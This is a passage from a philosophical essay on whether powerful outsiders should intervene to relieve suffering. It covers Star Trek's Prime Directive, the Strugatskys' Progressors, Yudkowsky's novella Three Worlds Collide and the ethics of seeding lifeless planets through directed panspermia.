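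Rulers also cannot give up their victims' claims. If a king refuses foreign help for people he is starving, his refusal does not morally count as theirs. Walzer's critics, including Beitz and David Luban, doubt that outsiders should presume a fit between a government and its people, because people may obey out of fear. Walzer could answer that outsiders often misjudge what the victims want, but that is a reason to find out, which the Prime Directive makes difficult.

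The rule fails most clearly when a whole civilisation is about to die. Suppose an asteroid is heading for an inhabited planet and a passing ship could deflect it unseen. None of the reasons for staying out supports letting it hit. The physics is simple, the ship takes no power over anyone, and a single push creates no dependency. The collision would end the civilisation's achievements, its self-determination and its contribution to variety. In a 1968 episode the *Enterprise* tries to deflect such an asteroid. But by 1994 the writers had made the rule so strict that Starfleet was said to have let 60 species die out.

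Defending the strict version of the Prime Directive requires believing that a civilisation's natural course is valuable whatever happens in it. The anthropologist Magoroh Maruyama, whom Freitas quotes, rejects the idea that a culture is perfect because it has taken thousands of years to evolve. Cultures always change, partly because of their neighbours. A rule against interference also defeats its own purpose if it forbids deflecting an asteroid that would destroy the civilisation it is meant to protect.

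### The Progressors

The Soviet novelists Arkady and Boris Strugatsky imagined the opposite policy. In several of their books, a peaceful and prosperous Earth sends secret agents to less advanced planets to speed up their development and spare them some of the horrors of Earth's history. The later novels call these agents Progressors.

*Hard to Be a God* (1964) describes an early stage of the policy. A historian from Earth lives disguised as a nobleman in a medieval kingdom whose chief minister is killing scholars. He may observe and may save individuals, but not overthrow the government. He asks a doctor what a god should do for the people. The doctor suggests giving them food, and the historian replies that the strong would take it from the weak. He raises similar objections to every further suggestion. In the end the doctor says it would be better to leave the people to go their own way,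 and the historian answers that he pities them too much to do so.

*The Inhabited Island* (1969) is about intervening in a society without understanding it. Maxim, a young man from Earth, is stranded on a planet whose rulers control the population with radiation from a network of towers. He destroys the control centre. An agent from Earth who has worked there for years then tells him that the country faces famine and inflation, and that sudden withdrawal from the radiation will drive many people mad. In later books Maxim works for a service on Earth that looks for signs of alien Progressors among humans, and he finds intervention much less attractive when his own planet may be the target.

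Both books show why it is hard to intervene only a little. An agent who saves one scholar at a time knows that he could save them all by removing the minister, but then he would have to govern. Neither book is evidence that intervention fails, because novelists choose how their stories end.

### One planet in three versions

In three hypothetical cases, a probe has spent a century watching a planet of 500 million people who farm and build in stone but have no modern medicine. In the first, a plague kills a third of their children, and the probe could release a cure unnoticed. In the second, there is no plague, but a fifth of the people are slaves and their owners control every government. In the third, the inhabitants have the same plague as in the first, but they notice the probe and ask it for help. The table shows how strongly each reason for staying out applies in each case.

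| Reason for staying out | Plague | Slave economy | Request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Weak for the cure, stronger for its later effects | Strong | Weaker, because the inhabitants can advise |
| Colonial record | Weak if the rescuer takes no power | Strong | Weak unless the helpers begin to rule |
| Own achievement | Weak | Strong, if the slaves could free themselves | Weak, if they ask to learn |
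| Dependency | Weak for a single cure | Strong, if the rescuer must keep order | Depends on how long the help lasts |
| Self-determination | Weak, since nobody chose the plague | Favours the slaves | Favours helping |
| Variety | Weak | Weak | Weak |

The case for curing the plague is strong, but a careful rescuer would have to consider population growth. If each woman has three children and two survive, the population is stable. If all three survive and families stay the same size, it grows by half in each generation and reaches 3.8 billion after five. McDougal and his colleagues advised against saving lives if doing so would probably increase the population and lower living standards. On Earth, people did have fewer children after child mortality fell, though often only decades later. The rescuer may therefore need to stay longer and help with farming or contraception as well. Leaving the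 plague alone to control the population would still be wrong, just as it would be wrong to introduce a plague for that purpose.

The responsibility to protect does not cover plagues. When Myanmar's military rulers obstructed foreign aid after a cyclone in 2008, the French foreign minister suggested invoking the principle, but other governments objected that it did not apply to natural disasters. This limit makes sense for military intervention, since most governments welcome doctors without being forced to, but victims of a disaster need help as much as victims of a crime.

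Slavery meets the conditions for intervention that Walzer and the United Nations set, because enslavement is a crime against humanity. Mill's general rule would seem to leave the slaves to fight alone, since their masters are native rulers. He admits that a people devoted to freedom may be too weak to defeat a foreign army. But slaves may also be too weak to defeat native masters who have all the weapons, so their defeat would not show that they valued freedom too little.

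A rescuer would find it hard to intervene without ending up ruling the planet. Between 1808 and 1860 the British navy seized about 1,600 slave ships off West Africa and freed some 150,000 people. But Britain also cited the slave trade as a reason for annexing Lagos in 1861. A rescuer might do better to shelter escaped slaves, or disable the weapons their owners use against them, than to appoint a governor.

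A request for help removes the objection from self-determination if it comes from the people who need the help. In the 1989 episode "Pen Pals", Picard is prepared to let a planet break apart until he hears a frightened girl calling for help over the radio. Her voice makes the suffering more direct, and Nagel and Waldmann found that directness affects how obliged people feel. Her call also gives him some evidence that the inhabitants want to be saved. But people cannot ask for help from a rescuer they do not know exists, so a rescuer that hides and waits for a request ensures that it will not receive one.

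A request for help also does not oblige the rescuer to do everything the aliens ask. S. W. Greenwood objected that Haley's rule would require a captain to hand over his ship and crew to any alien who asked for them. If the slave owners asked for weapons, a rescuer should refuse. Mill thought that foreigners who helped a government keep down its people were almost always supporting despotism.

People may also not ask for help because they see nothing wrong. Lifeboat Foundation's *What If the Third World is in Outer Space?* (2014) imagines aliens who live half as long as humans because they lack the right infrastructure, but who think their lives are fine. It considers four policies, from imposing civilisation regardless of the consequences to trading and asking no questions. A middle course would be to leave supplies and a few temporary advisers, as development agencies do. A rescuer could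 at least tell the aliens that longer lives are possible, but the Prime Directive would forbid this, and they would remain content without knowing what they were missing.

### A rescuer that makes no mistakes

Some of the reasons for staying out are reasons for caution, and others would apply even to an infallible agent. Suppose that a successful intervention relieves an amount of suffering *B*, a failed one adds an amount *H*, and any intervention costs the society *V* in lost independence, achievement and variety. If *p* is the probability of success, intervening is better than staying out when

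*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* > *V*.

Someone who supports non-intervention only out of caution gives no weight to independence, achievement or variety, so *V* is zero. If failure would add three times as much suffering as success would relieve, the rescuer should then stay out unless its chance of success is above 75%. This reason for staying out weakens as the rescuer becomes more reliable, and it disappears for an agent that never fails. For that agent, *p* is 1 and the condition for intervening is *B* > *V*. Non-intervention can then be right only if independence, achievement or variety matters more than the suffering the agent would relieve.

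Walzer isolates this question by imagining an oppressive religious dictatorship in Algeria with deep roots in the country's history. Sweden has a chemical that, once in the water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. They would lose their political and religious culture without missing it, and would live in freedom and security. Nothing can go wrong, yet Walzer thinks Sweden should not use the chemical. Many people will agree with him, since the chemical would replace Algerians' wants with other people's rather than help them get what they want.

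The example supports a positive value for *V*, but not always a large one. Curing a plague barely reduces people's independence, because it leaves their beliefs and loyalties as they were. Freeing slaves may increase a society's self-determination, because many more of its members can then take part in running it. If *V* is large only when a rescuer changes minds or takes over a government, an infallible agent would still have a duty to do a great deal. Those who regard self-determination as a right, rather than as one good to weigh against others, will dislike including it in a calculation. But even Walzer allows the right to be overridden to stop massacre and slavery.

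Staying away also doesn't make a weaker civilisation fully independent. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person chooses not to. By this standard, an agent that could remake a planet already dominates its inhabitants. To make them freer, it would have to give them some control over what it may do, which it cannot do while hiding from them.

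An agent that could predict people's choices perfectly could follow Haley's rule without making contact, because it would know what they would say if it asked. In the case of the plague, it could act on that knowledge much as a surgeon acts for an unconscious patient. The decision would be harder if the agent foresaw that everyone, including those who suffered most, would say no.

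## Three Worlds Collide and beings who refuse rescue

In most of these cases, humans are the possible rescuers. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), humans want to rescue the children of one alien species, but a second, stronger species wants to rescue humans, who would rather be left as they are. Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published the novella in instalments on a blog.

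### The three species and the offer

A human starship investigating an exploded star meets aliens whom its crew call the Babyeaters. The first instalment, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, explains how they evolved. Their ancestors took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and each tribe kept its young together in pens. There was never enough food, so tribes did better if the adults ate most of the young and punished any parent who hid or spared a child. A parent may have a hundred children, of whom one survives. The children can talk, and they protest and run away. Their parents love them and regard eating them as the noblest sacrifice. Their word for "good" means to eat children. They acquired the technology to have only one child at a time but chose not to use it.

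Some of the crew want to invade and save the children, but they cannot agree on what to do when the children grow up and want to eat children of their own. One officer suggests altering the aliens' genes so that they have one child at a time. The ship's expert on alien psychology thinks the altered aliens would loathe themselves for being unable to eat babies.

A third ship arrives, from a species that the humans come to call the Superhappies. They have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves, and they feel the suffering of others as their own. Their technology is so advanced that humans could not hold them off. They propose that all three species change:

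- **The Babyeaters** would eat their young only before the young became sentient. The young would still run and scream, but they would not become self-aware until after the hunt.
- **Humans and Babyeaters** would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.
- **The Superhappies** would learn to enjoy more complex pleasures, make art that humans like and acquire a sense of humour.
- **Humans and Superhappies** would compensate the Babyeaters by having extra infants and eating most of them just before they became sentient.

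The Superhappies intend to impose these terms on the Babyeaters by force if necessary. Akon, the human commander, admits that the offer is fairer than anything his crew had considered, since none of them had thought of compensating the Babyeaters.

Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending", humanity accepts the Superhappies' terms. A quarter of the ship's crew kill themselves when they learn them, and on Earth many parents kill their children as well as themselves. Akon pinches his arm to feel pain one last time, boards a Superhappy ship and lives happily from then on. In the "True Ending", an officer stuns Akon and takes command. The crew fly home to the colony of Huygens and blow up its star. This kills about 15 billion people and cuts the aliens off from the rest of humanity, though the Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters.

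### One argument used twice

When one of the crew wonders whether the young Babyeaters might want their parents to eat them, the psychologist replies that of course they don't, because the children run. The Superhappies' spokeswoman later makes the same point about humans. Akon protests, "But we chose this; this is what we want." She answers that human children did not choose it. A child in pain calls for it to stop, without thinking about what the pain means.

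In both cases, some beings suffer and want it to stop, and the adults of their species defend the suffering as part of a good life. The stronger party decides that this defence is not good enough. Anyone who accepts this argument against the Babyeaters therefore has to explain why it does not also work against humans.

The Superhappies want more than to end their own distress. They say that if they met a species they could not change, they would alter themselves to stop sharing its pain but keep the urge to relieve it. Since they could end their own distress without interfering with humanity, their case for intervening rests on human suffering.

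Yudkowsky's own answer comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. He says he wrote the story partly to illustrate a naturalistic view, on which moral facts are not commands written into the universe that would persuade any intelligent being. The Babyeaters try to find an argument that would persuade the humans, telling the crew that eating most of a large brood makes a species evolve faster and survive longer, but nobody on board is convinced. The Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity, tells Akon that neither alien species is evidence that humans have gone wrong, because the aliens "are not asking the same question".

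On this view, premise 1 of the argument for rescue can be true even if a well-informed Babyeater would never care about it. Humans could save the children without first persuading their parents, but the Superhappies could also alter humans without persuading them. The view also doesn't settle the disagreement among humans about pain, since Pearce appeals to human values in arguing that pain should be abolished.

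### Refusing for oneself and refusing for someone else

An obvious difference between the two rescues is consent, since the Babyeater children would welcome rescue and the human adults reject it. The comparison changes once it includes the Babyeater adults and the human children.

| | What they suffer | Do they want it to stop? | Who refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeater children | Slow digestion while conscious | Yes | Their parents |
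| Human children | Ordinary injuries and upsets | Yes, at the time | Their parents |
| Babyeater adults | Ordinary pain, and the loss of children they love | Not on these terms | They do |
| Human adults | Ordinary pain, embarrassment and heartbreak | Not on these terms | They do |

In both species, an adult can refuse help for himself, but his refusal does not settle what should happen to anyone else, including children. Similarly, courts in many countries let adults refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even if they will die without it, but order one for a child whose parents object. A community's right to run its own affairs does not justify what the Babyeaters do either, because the victims had no part in the community's decisions.

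The Superhappies have a good case for helping human children. In the story, human doctors only partly numb a ten-year-old's broken finger. The child wants the pain to stop, and the doctors seem to have no right to let it continue.

Still, a child who wants her finger to stop hurting is not asking anyone to change her nature. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", which forbids adults from closing off choices a child could make when she grows up. Unlike an anaesthetic, a permanent alteration may close off those choices. One reader of the original instalments suggested switching off everyone's capacity for pain at birth and letting people switch it on later if they wished.

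Few people who had grown up without pain would want to try it, so this policy would probably produce a painless humanity. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for such cases in 2006. People who would object to either increasing or decreasing something should explain why the present amount is best. Otherwise they may just prefer what they are used to. People who want to keep pain, but would not inflict it on a painless society, seem to fail the test. They could reply that changing a society in either direction causes harm, such as the fear and the suicides in the first ending. That would be a reason to leave existing adults alone, but it does little to justify raising the next generation to feel pain.

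### Refusals that an outsider might distrust

The Superhappies could also argue that humans value pain only because they have always had to live with it. Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" when someone has adjusted it to fit poor options. Jon Elster's standard example, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen has often cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health but only 2.5% of widows did. The widows were probably no healthier, and Sen thought they had learned to expect so little that they did not complain.

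If people can get used to deprivation, a rescuer should not take every refusal at face value. But an outsider who discounts every refusal will never discover that he is wrong. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with serious disabilities, and more than half described their quality of life as good or excellent. Many non-disabled people would have guessed fewer, but it would be arrogant to dismiss these answers as a sign that the respondents had merely got used to deprivation.

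Elster's account does not fit the humans in the story very well. Their ancestors debated whether to abolish pain when biotechnology made it possible, and decided against it, so a life without pain was available to them. But the Babyeaters also turned down an available alternative, so this does not distinguish the two species.

If a rescue changes what people want, asking them again afterwards does not help to justify it. Akon expects altered humans to regret not having eaten their infants sooner. A treatment that can cause that regret can make people grateful for anything, just as the Swedish chemical in Walzer's example would leave every Algerian content. Later approval is better evidence when the treatment leaves a person's values unchanged, as when a patient who is glad to have had an operation judges it by the same standards as before.

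Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders who suspect an adaptive preference should discuss it with the people who hold it before trying to change anything. This seems right for a cosmic rescuer too, provided that the rescuer does not leave victims in agony during the discussion. The Superhappies gave humanity a few weeks, but they spent that time dealing with the Babyeaters.

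### The difference in severity

The ship's engineer works out that a Babyeater's brain is a nugget of crystal that resists digestion. An eaten child therefore remains conscious, and probably in great pain, for about a month after the rest of its body has gone. Another officer says that each year the Babyeaters kill ten times as many children as there are adults. These figures imply that at any given moment about 10 × 1/12, or 0.83, children are dying in this way for every living adult, which is far worse than anything humans suffer in the story.

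On a threshold view, the agony of the Babyeater children takes priority over any amount of embarrassment, so one can consistently support invading the Babyeaters and oppose altering humans. This is harder on a view that simply adds up suffering, because the minor troubles of billions of humans over decades might make a large total. Even on that view, the children should come first, and the Superhappies do put them first.

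The Canadian science-fiction novelist Peter Watts recommended the story's early instalments in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009). He praised the strangeness of the aliens and the crew's difficulty in saying exactly why eating babies is wrong. One commenter on his post called the Superhappies' reaction to "mild" human suffering excessive. Someone objected in reply that "mild" and "extreme" depend on what a person is used to, since two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall to a starving man and a hardship to Bill Gates. The reply's author concluded that it is dangerous to treat the human baseline as a universal standard.

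The objection shows that circumstances are a poor guide to suffering, but experiences can still be compared. The first participant answered that what matters is how bad the experience is for the one who has it. If Gates suffered more on his two bowls of rice, his suffering would be worse. By the same reasoning, a Superhappy's horror at a human's broken heart is poor evidence of how much the human is suffering. A rescuer would need to know what heartbreak is like for humans, and what a month of being digested is like for the Babyeaters' children. The same participant pointed out that people judging the Babyeaters' morality usually consider only the 1% who survive, although the view of the other 99% matters at least as much.

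If only severe suffering justifies rescue, humans are not fully exempt, because burns and some cancers can also cause unbearable agony. A rescuer who relieved people's embarrassment but left them in this agony would be making a strange exception for our species.

### Whether people need pain for what they value

Akon tells the Superhappies that they too accept some pain, since they hurt when others hurt and would presumably think less of themselves if they didn't. Many people similarly believe that grief is part of love, or that an achievement means more if it was hard. The Babyeaters hold an even stronger version of this belief, and in their theory of literature every story is about personal sacrifice and loss.

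The two cases differ in who suffers. A climber who accepts frostbite to reach a summit suffers for her own achievement, while a Babyeater parent proves his loyalty to the tribe mostly through his child's suffering. Valuing sacrifice can justify accepting pain oneself, but it doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on someone else.

The belief may also be wrong about how much pain people need. Pain helps protect people from injury: babies born unable to feel any bite their tongues and break bones without noticing, and some die young. But in 2019 researchers described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman in her seventies who has a rare genetic makeup and has hardly ever felt pain, anxiety or fear. She sometimes notices that she has burned herself only when she smells her skin. She has also married, raised children and worked as a teacher. Her life does not look empty, though one woman cannot show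 what a whole society would be like.

Pearce answers the worry about striving by proposing the same "gradients of bliss" for people that he proposes for animals. He has suggested that if present experience runs from −10 to +10, future experience might run from about +70 to +100. Multiplying every value by 1.5 and adding 85 would produce that range. The examples and their scores are invented.

| Experience | Now | After the change |
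|---|---|---|
| Breaking a leg | −8 | 73 |
| Rejection by someone you love | −4 | 79 |
| An ordinary afternoon | 0 | 85 |
| Finishing a book after years of work | +6 | 94 |

The order is unchanged, and each gap is 1.5 times as large. Someone choosing by these scores would make the same choices as before between any two of these experiences, and between any two gambles on them. She would still avoid breaking her leg and have a reason to finish the book. Her decisions would change when she compared living with not living, because even the worst day would now be worth having.

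This "gradient" of well-being leaves room for choice and effort, unlike the caricature of humanity lying about in constant, uniform pleasure. It may not preserve everything, though. A widow whose grief felt like +73 would miss her husband and want him back, but some people, who value grief partly because it hurts, would say she was no longer grieving. Their view is a reason to let them keep their grief, but it does little to justify preserving agony for everyone else.

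### Whether the altered being is the one who was suffering

Akon fears becoming something "that wasn't quite him". If he is right, the Superhappies would be replacing him with someone happier rather than relieving his suffering. The rescue would then be closer to killing, which raises a separate question about premise 4.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which comes in degrees. An altered Akon would presumably keep his memories and friends. He would lose pain and some kinds of shame, and gain a wish to eat infants that would have horrified him before. On Parfit's account, much of what matters would survive. Many people choose suicide over being altered, which Akon cannot understand. Suicide is an odd way to avoid losing some of these connections,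 because it ends all of them.

A person can also survive a change and still have reason to resent it. A woman of 25 has changed more since she was five than Akon would in an afternoon, but much of her change came from her own experiences and decisions. The real complaint seems to be that the Superhappies would give Akon new values without giving him any reason to hold them, and it depends on consent as much as on identity.

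The objection to rescue is weaker for the Babyeater children. According to the psychologist, they have not yet developed the adult instinct to punish those who break the group's code, so a rescuer who prevented it from developing would not take away anything they already had or cared about. For later generations, the Superhappies' plan is not a rescue in the usual sense, because most of the young would never become sentient and there would be no victims to save. This would satisfy someone whose only aim was to prevent suffering, but someone who wanted these children to grow up would feel that the plan had prevented their lives as well as their deaths.

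The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences change people so much that they cannot know in advance what the experience will be like or how much they will value it afterwards. If becoming a Superhappy is one of these experiences, a human offered the change does not fully know what he would be accepting or refusing. He therefore cannot refuse on the grounds that he knows the new life would be worse, though he can still refuse because he wishes to go on as he is.

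### The value of lives that nobody rescues

People can suffer a great deal and still be glad of their lives, so a rescuer who looks only at the suffering may destroy something good. The Confessor, who was a violent criminal and drug dealer in his youth, says he will not call humanity's painful path a mistake. A rescuer would see an obvious case for intervening in his life, yet he regards the suffering as part of what it took to reach a better world.

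Robert Nozick's experience machine supports part of this objection. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, without their knowing that it wasn't real. Most people say they would not plug in. Nozick concluded that we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely experience doing so. If that is right, a life can have value that a tally of pleasure and pain would leave out.

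The experience machine thought experiment proves less than it first appears to, because the machine takes away contact with reality as well as unhappiness. Felipe De Brigard (2010) told people that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he gave no details of their real life, 46% chose to stay. When he said that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% chose to stay. People seem to value both reality and what they are used to, but many will give up reality to escape a bad enough life.

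The Superhappies also live in the real world. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* points out that they explore, make friends and have better science than humans, so the usual reasons for pitying someone who does nothing but enjoy himself do not apply to them. Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, but the essay suggests that being Socrates dissatisfied is much harder to defend when one could be Archimedes satisfied.

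Bernard Williams offered another defence of refusing rescue in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined well-informed and fair-minded aliens who plan to run our affairs for the best, and thought that a human could reasonably ask "Which side are you on?" Loyalty to one's own kind may well excuse resistance, but it would excuse the Babyeaters equally. A Babyeater child asked the same question might well choose the invaders.

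Those who give priority to suffering reply, more basically, that the value one person finds in his life does not compensate someone else for unbearable pain. A contented human can say that his own sorrows were worth it, but the Babyeater child in its parent's stomach gains nothing from his contentment. As with wild animals, a victim's claim to help does not depend on whether most of its species live well. This reply is convincing for lives of unbearable pain, but it does not justify altering people who would call their own lives good, since they can reasonably say that they were never victims.

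### Which ending is better

Yudkowsky says the story was "widely popular and widely criticized". According to All The Tropes, one of the most common reactions is that the "Normal Ending" is better than the "True Ending". Other readers of the original instalments thought the Superhappies' bargain was absurdly one-sided, because they considered jokes and art too little in exchange for giving up one's identity.

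The second ending is hard to defend. Killing 15 billion people to spare the rest from alteration is worth it only if being altered is bad enough compared with dying. If the rest of humanity numbered 150 billion, each alteration would have to be at least a tenth as bad as a death. If they numbered 1.5 trillion, it would have to be at least a hundredth as bad. The story does not give the total. A defender cannot simply add future generations to it, because someone born without pain would lose nothing she had ever had. The people of Huygens also did not agree to the exchange. When their president demands time to evacuate the planet, her own Confessor makes her unconscious.

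The crew also leave the Babyeaters to have their minds changed by force, after killing billions of people to prevent the same thing happening to humans. This is defensible for the children, whose rescue does not depend on their parents' consent. It is much less defensible for the adults, who lose control over their own minds, which humans avoided only because they were able to blow up a star.

The Superhappies could have made a better offer than the one that leads to the story's two endings. They could have saved the Babyeater children, stopped the adults from harming more of them, given human children proper pain relief, and let adults of both species accept or decline any change to themselves. A negative utilitarian would object that some adults would then keep suffering unnecessarily. Most of those adults would at least have chosen to, provided the offer remained open. It would need to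 remain open because someone who declines help on an ordinary day may beg for it during the worst pain of her life.

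## Seeding a lifeless planet and sterilising a living one

A lifeless planet has no one to rescue or to object, but if an agent sent microbes there, animals might evolve and suffer for hundreds of millions of years. If the agent instead ended all life on an inhabited planet, the suffering there would stop. The first case tests whether a duty to relieve suffering also forbids creating it, and the second tests whether a rescuer could ever fulfil that duty by ending lives instead of improving them.

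### Microbes for other planets

In 1973 Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that another civilisation might have started life on Earth by sending microbes here, an idea they called directed panspermia. As Tomasik (2014) recounts, they calculated that a ship travelling at a thousandth of the speed of light could reach anywhere in the galaxy within 100 million years. Bacteria could probably survive the journey at temperatures near absolute zero, though mice or people might not. Crick and Orgel did not want humanity to send microbes yet, because other planets might already have life, but they seemed to approve of doing so if we turned out to be alone in the galaxy.

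The chemist Michael Mautner has been urging humanity to seed lifeless planets with microbes since the 1970s. *Panspermia is meant to maintain Earth's evolutionary path*, in Maclean's, describes his plan to launch pods of microbes on thin sails, which sunlight would push along at 36,000 km per hour. At that speed, the pods would need at least 12 million years to reach the nearest large star-forming clouds. Dust and asteroids there would collect the pods and keep them frozen until some of the asteroids hit young planets. Centauri Dreams' *Directed Panspermia* (2010) reports that a group of supporters, the Society for Life in Space, wants to launch missions by 2050.

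The physicist Claudius Gros would choose targets more carefully. In *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016), he proposes sending robotic probes to planets that will not stay habitable long enough for complex life to evolve unaided. He answers the objection that life there would die out anyway by arguing that the value of being alive does not come from avoiding death. In *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019), he considers planets around small red stars where early oxygen may prevent life from starting, although life from elsewhere could thrive. A probe would abandon its mission if it detected life from orbit.

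A search for life on the target planet might miss microbes underground. Gros points out that nobody feels guilty about killing a few billion bacteria by brushing their teeth, though he grants that alien microbes may matter more because of what they could evolve into. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia*, which discusses a paper by Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden, stresses that senders need to know beforehand whether a planetary system has life.

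### The case from the value of life

The people who launched the microbes would probably never see the result. Gary O'Brien (2022) concludes in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* that only values independent of human well-being could justify such a mission.

Mautner values all life based on genes and proteins, whether or not it can feel, a view he calls "biotic ethics". His "panbiotic ethics" adds the aim of filling the galaxy with such life. According to Tomasik, Mautner measures success in kilogram-years, the mass of living matter multiplied by the time it lasts. Mautner adds that the quality of life matters too and that we may wish to maximise conscious life. But animals make up less than half a per cent of the mass of life on Earth, so by his measure a planet with only bacteria and plants would score almost as well as ours. In principle, senders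 could achieve nearly everything the measure counts without creating any being that can suffer, but they would have to stop animals from evolving, and nobody knows how to do that.

Mautner also argues that all organisms strive to survive and reproduce, and that this shows the purpose of life. Tomasik objects that "purpose" can mean either what living things tend to do or what a person has reason to aim for. He seems to be right, since malaria parasites also strive to survive and reproduce, and nobody has a duty to help them.

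The Finnish philosopher Oskari Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, sets out a more careful case:

- Earth can support life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but life could last much longer elsewhere in the galaxy.
- It is better for life to exist than not.
- Life may be rare in the galaxy.
- Humanity may die out before it gets another chance to spread life.

Sivula concludes that humanity has a prima facie duty to seed other planets, a duty that holds unless something outweighs it. To support the claim that life is valuable, he adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Routley. The last person on Earth knows that all other life will die painlessly after her death. She could save part of it with some effort, but she does not bother. Sivula expects most people to think she acts wrongly, although her choice harms no other human.

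Sivula also compares seeding to moving rare plants and animals off an island before lava covers it. But the island's animals already exist and would burn if nobody moved them, while the animals that might evolve from a pod of microbes will never exist unless someone launches it. *A longtermist case for directed panspermia* overlooks this difference when it warns that, without seeding, the expanding Sun will engulf "future persons", since the Sun cannot engulf people who never exist. Creating life on an empty planet is not a rescue, because nobody there is in danger, though people who value life itself can still want more of it.

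In Sivula's framework, the value of seeding depends on which living things matter in themselves and how common life already is. Anthropocentrists value only humans for their own sake. Strong biocentrists value every living thing this way, while weak biocentrists value only sentient or sufficiently complex ones. The table summarises his assessment before he considers suffering.

| Value of seeding | Life is rare | Only simple life is common | Complex life is common |
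|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | Low | Low | Low |
| Weak biocentrism | High | High | Low |
| Strong biocentrism | Very high | Depends on whether diversity matters | Unclear |

Sivula at first finds that uncertainty about which theory is correct favours seeding, because seeding could do enormous good on some views and would mostly waste money on the others. This argument works only if no plausible view counts seeding as very bad, but a view on which the animals' suffering matters might. The rarity of life also makes little difference to someone who counts only how beings feel, because an animal's agony is just as bad whether or not a million other planets have animals.

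### The animals that would evolve

Weak biocentrists have a particular problem because the complex life they hope for is the kind most likely to suffer. If the microbes never evolve into anything else, the mission harms nobody but fails to produce what these biocentrists value.

O'Brien gives two arguments against seeding. He first predicts that its value would be negative, because the structural features of natural selection that explain why suffering is so common on Earth would also operate on the new planet. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* reports that he means scarcity and conflict. This argument depends partly on whether suffering outweighs happiness in the wild, which remains uncertain.

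His other argument, which doesn't depend on a total, is that those who create sentient beings have duties to them, much as parents do, and that someone who launches microbes across the galaxy cannot fulfil those duties. The senders could not feed or protect the animals, or even learn that they existed. A defender might reply that an animal cannot complain of an act without which it would never have lived. But most people would blame parents who conceived a child knowing that they would abandon it, even if the child's life was just worth living. If this is right, a civilisation that seeded a planet and later became able to help would owe the animals there more than it owed animals on a planet it had merely discovered.

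A discussion on Centauri Dreams responds to warnings about suffering with the argument that all life involves suffering, yet we choose life for ourselves. Most human adults do, but that provides little support for choosing life on behalf of a tadpole that will starve within a week. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* adds that new beings cannot consent to the risks of living and have no easy way out once born. It also argues that there is something presumptuous about creating a being for the sake of a value, such as the worth of ecosystems, that is unrelated to how its life feels to it.

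Sivula recommends that humanity wait until researchers know more about animal welfare and whether anyone could seed a planet without creating much suffering. In *To seed or not to seed*, Sandberg and Soryl (2025) also call for a temporary moratorium, because nobody can predict the long-term outcome, the act may be irreversible, and countries do not coordinate their use of space technology. Sandberg says in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that he and Soryl lean towards opposite views, one giving more weight to life itself and the other to welfare. This makes their agreement on waiting more impressive.

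The lack of coordination matters because seeding might be cheap enough for a small country or a wealthy individual. According to Centauri Dreams, Sandberg and Soryl think a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores would be enough. One hardy species can survive a radiation dose equal to hundreds of millions of years of Earth's natural background. Sandberg and Soryl also suggest that genetic changes might make evolution on the new planet about 1,000 times faster. If that applied throughout evolution, the three billion years between the first life on Earth and the first animals would shrink to three million.

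Sandberg and Soryl estimate that waiting also means losing the chance to seed about a billion potentially habitable planets each year, as galaxies move out of reach. This is a tiny share of the planets within reach, and it is a loss only if seeding is good. If the animals' lives would be terrible, being unable to seed the planets would prevent that suffering.

Humanity's possible extinction is a better reason to hurry. Sivula cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance that humanity will not survive the next century. Suppose that seeding is worth +100 if it turns out well and −100 if it turns out badly, and that a century of research would show which to expect. If *g* is the probability that it turns out well, seeding now has an expected value of 100*g* − 100(1 − *g*). Waiting has an expected value of (5/6) × 100*g*, because humanity has a five in six chance of surviving the century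 and would then seed only if the outcome would be good. Seeding now is better only if *g* is above 6/7, or about 86%. If a bad outcome is worth −300 instead, *g* must be above about 95%. These thresholds assume, optimistically, that research would settle the question, but nobody today has good grounds for anything like that much confidence.

### The logger argument

People who oppose seeding often face an awkward question about the animals that already exist. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* calls it the logger argument, after a phrase that Tyler John and Jeff Sebo used for the idea that people should destroy habitats for the good of the animals living there. The paper finds no exact statement of the argument in academic writing but says that versions of it are common in conversation. It runs roughly as follows:

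1. Suppose that life in the wild is so bad that it would be wrong to create new wild animals on another planet.
2. Then it would be right to get rid of the wild animals on Earth.
3. But that would clearly be wrong.
4. So it is not wrong to create new ones.

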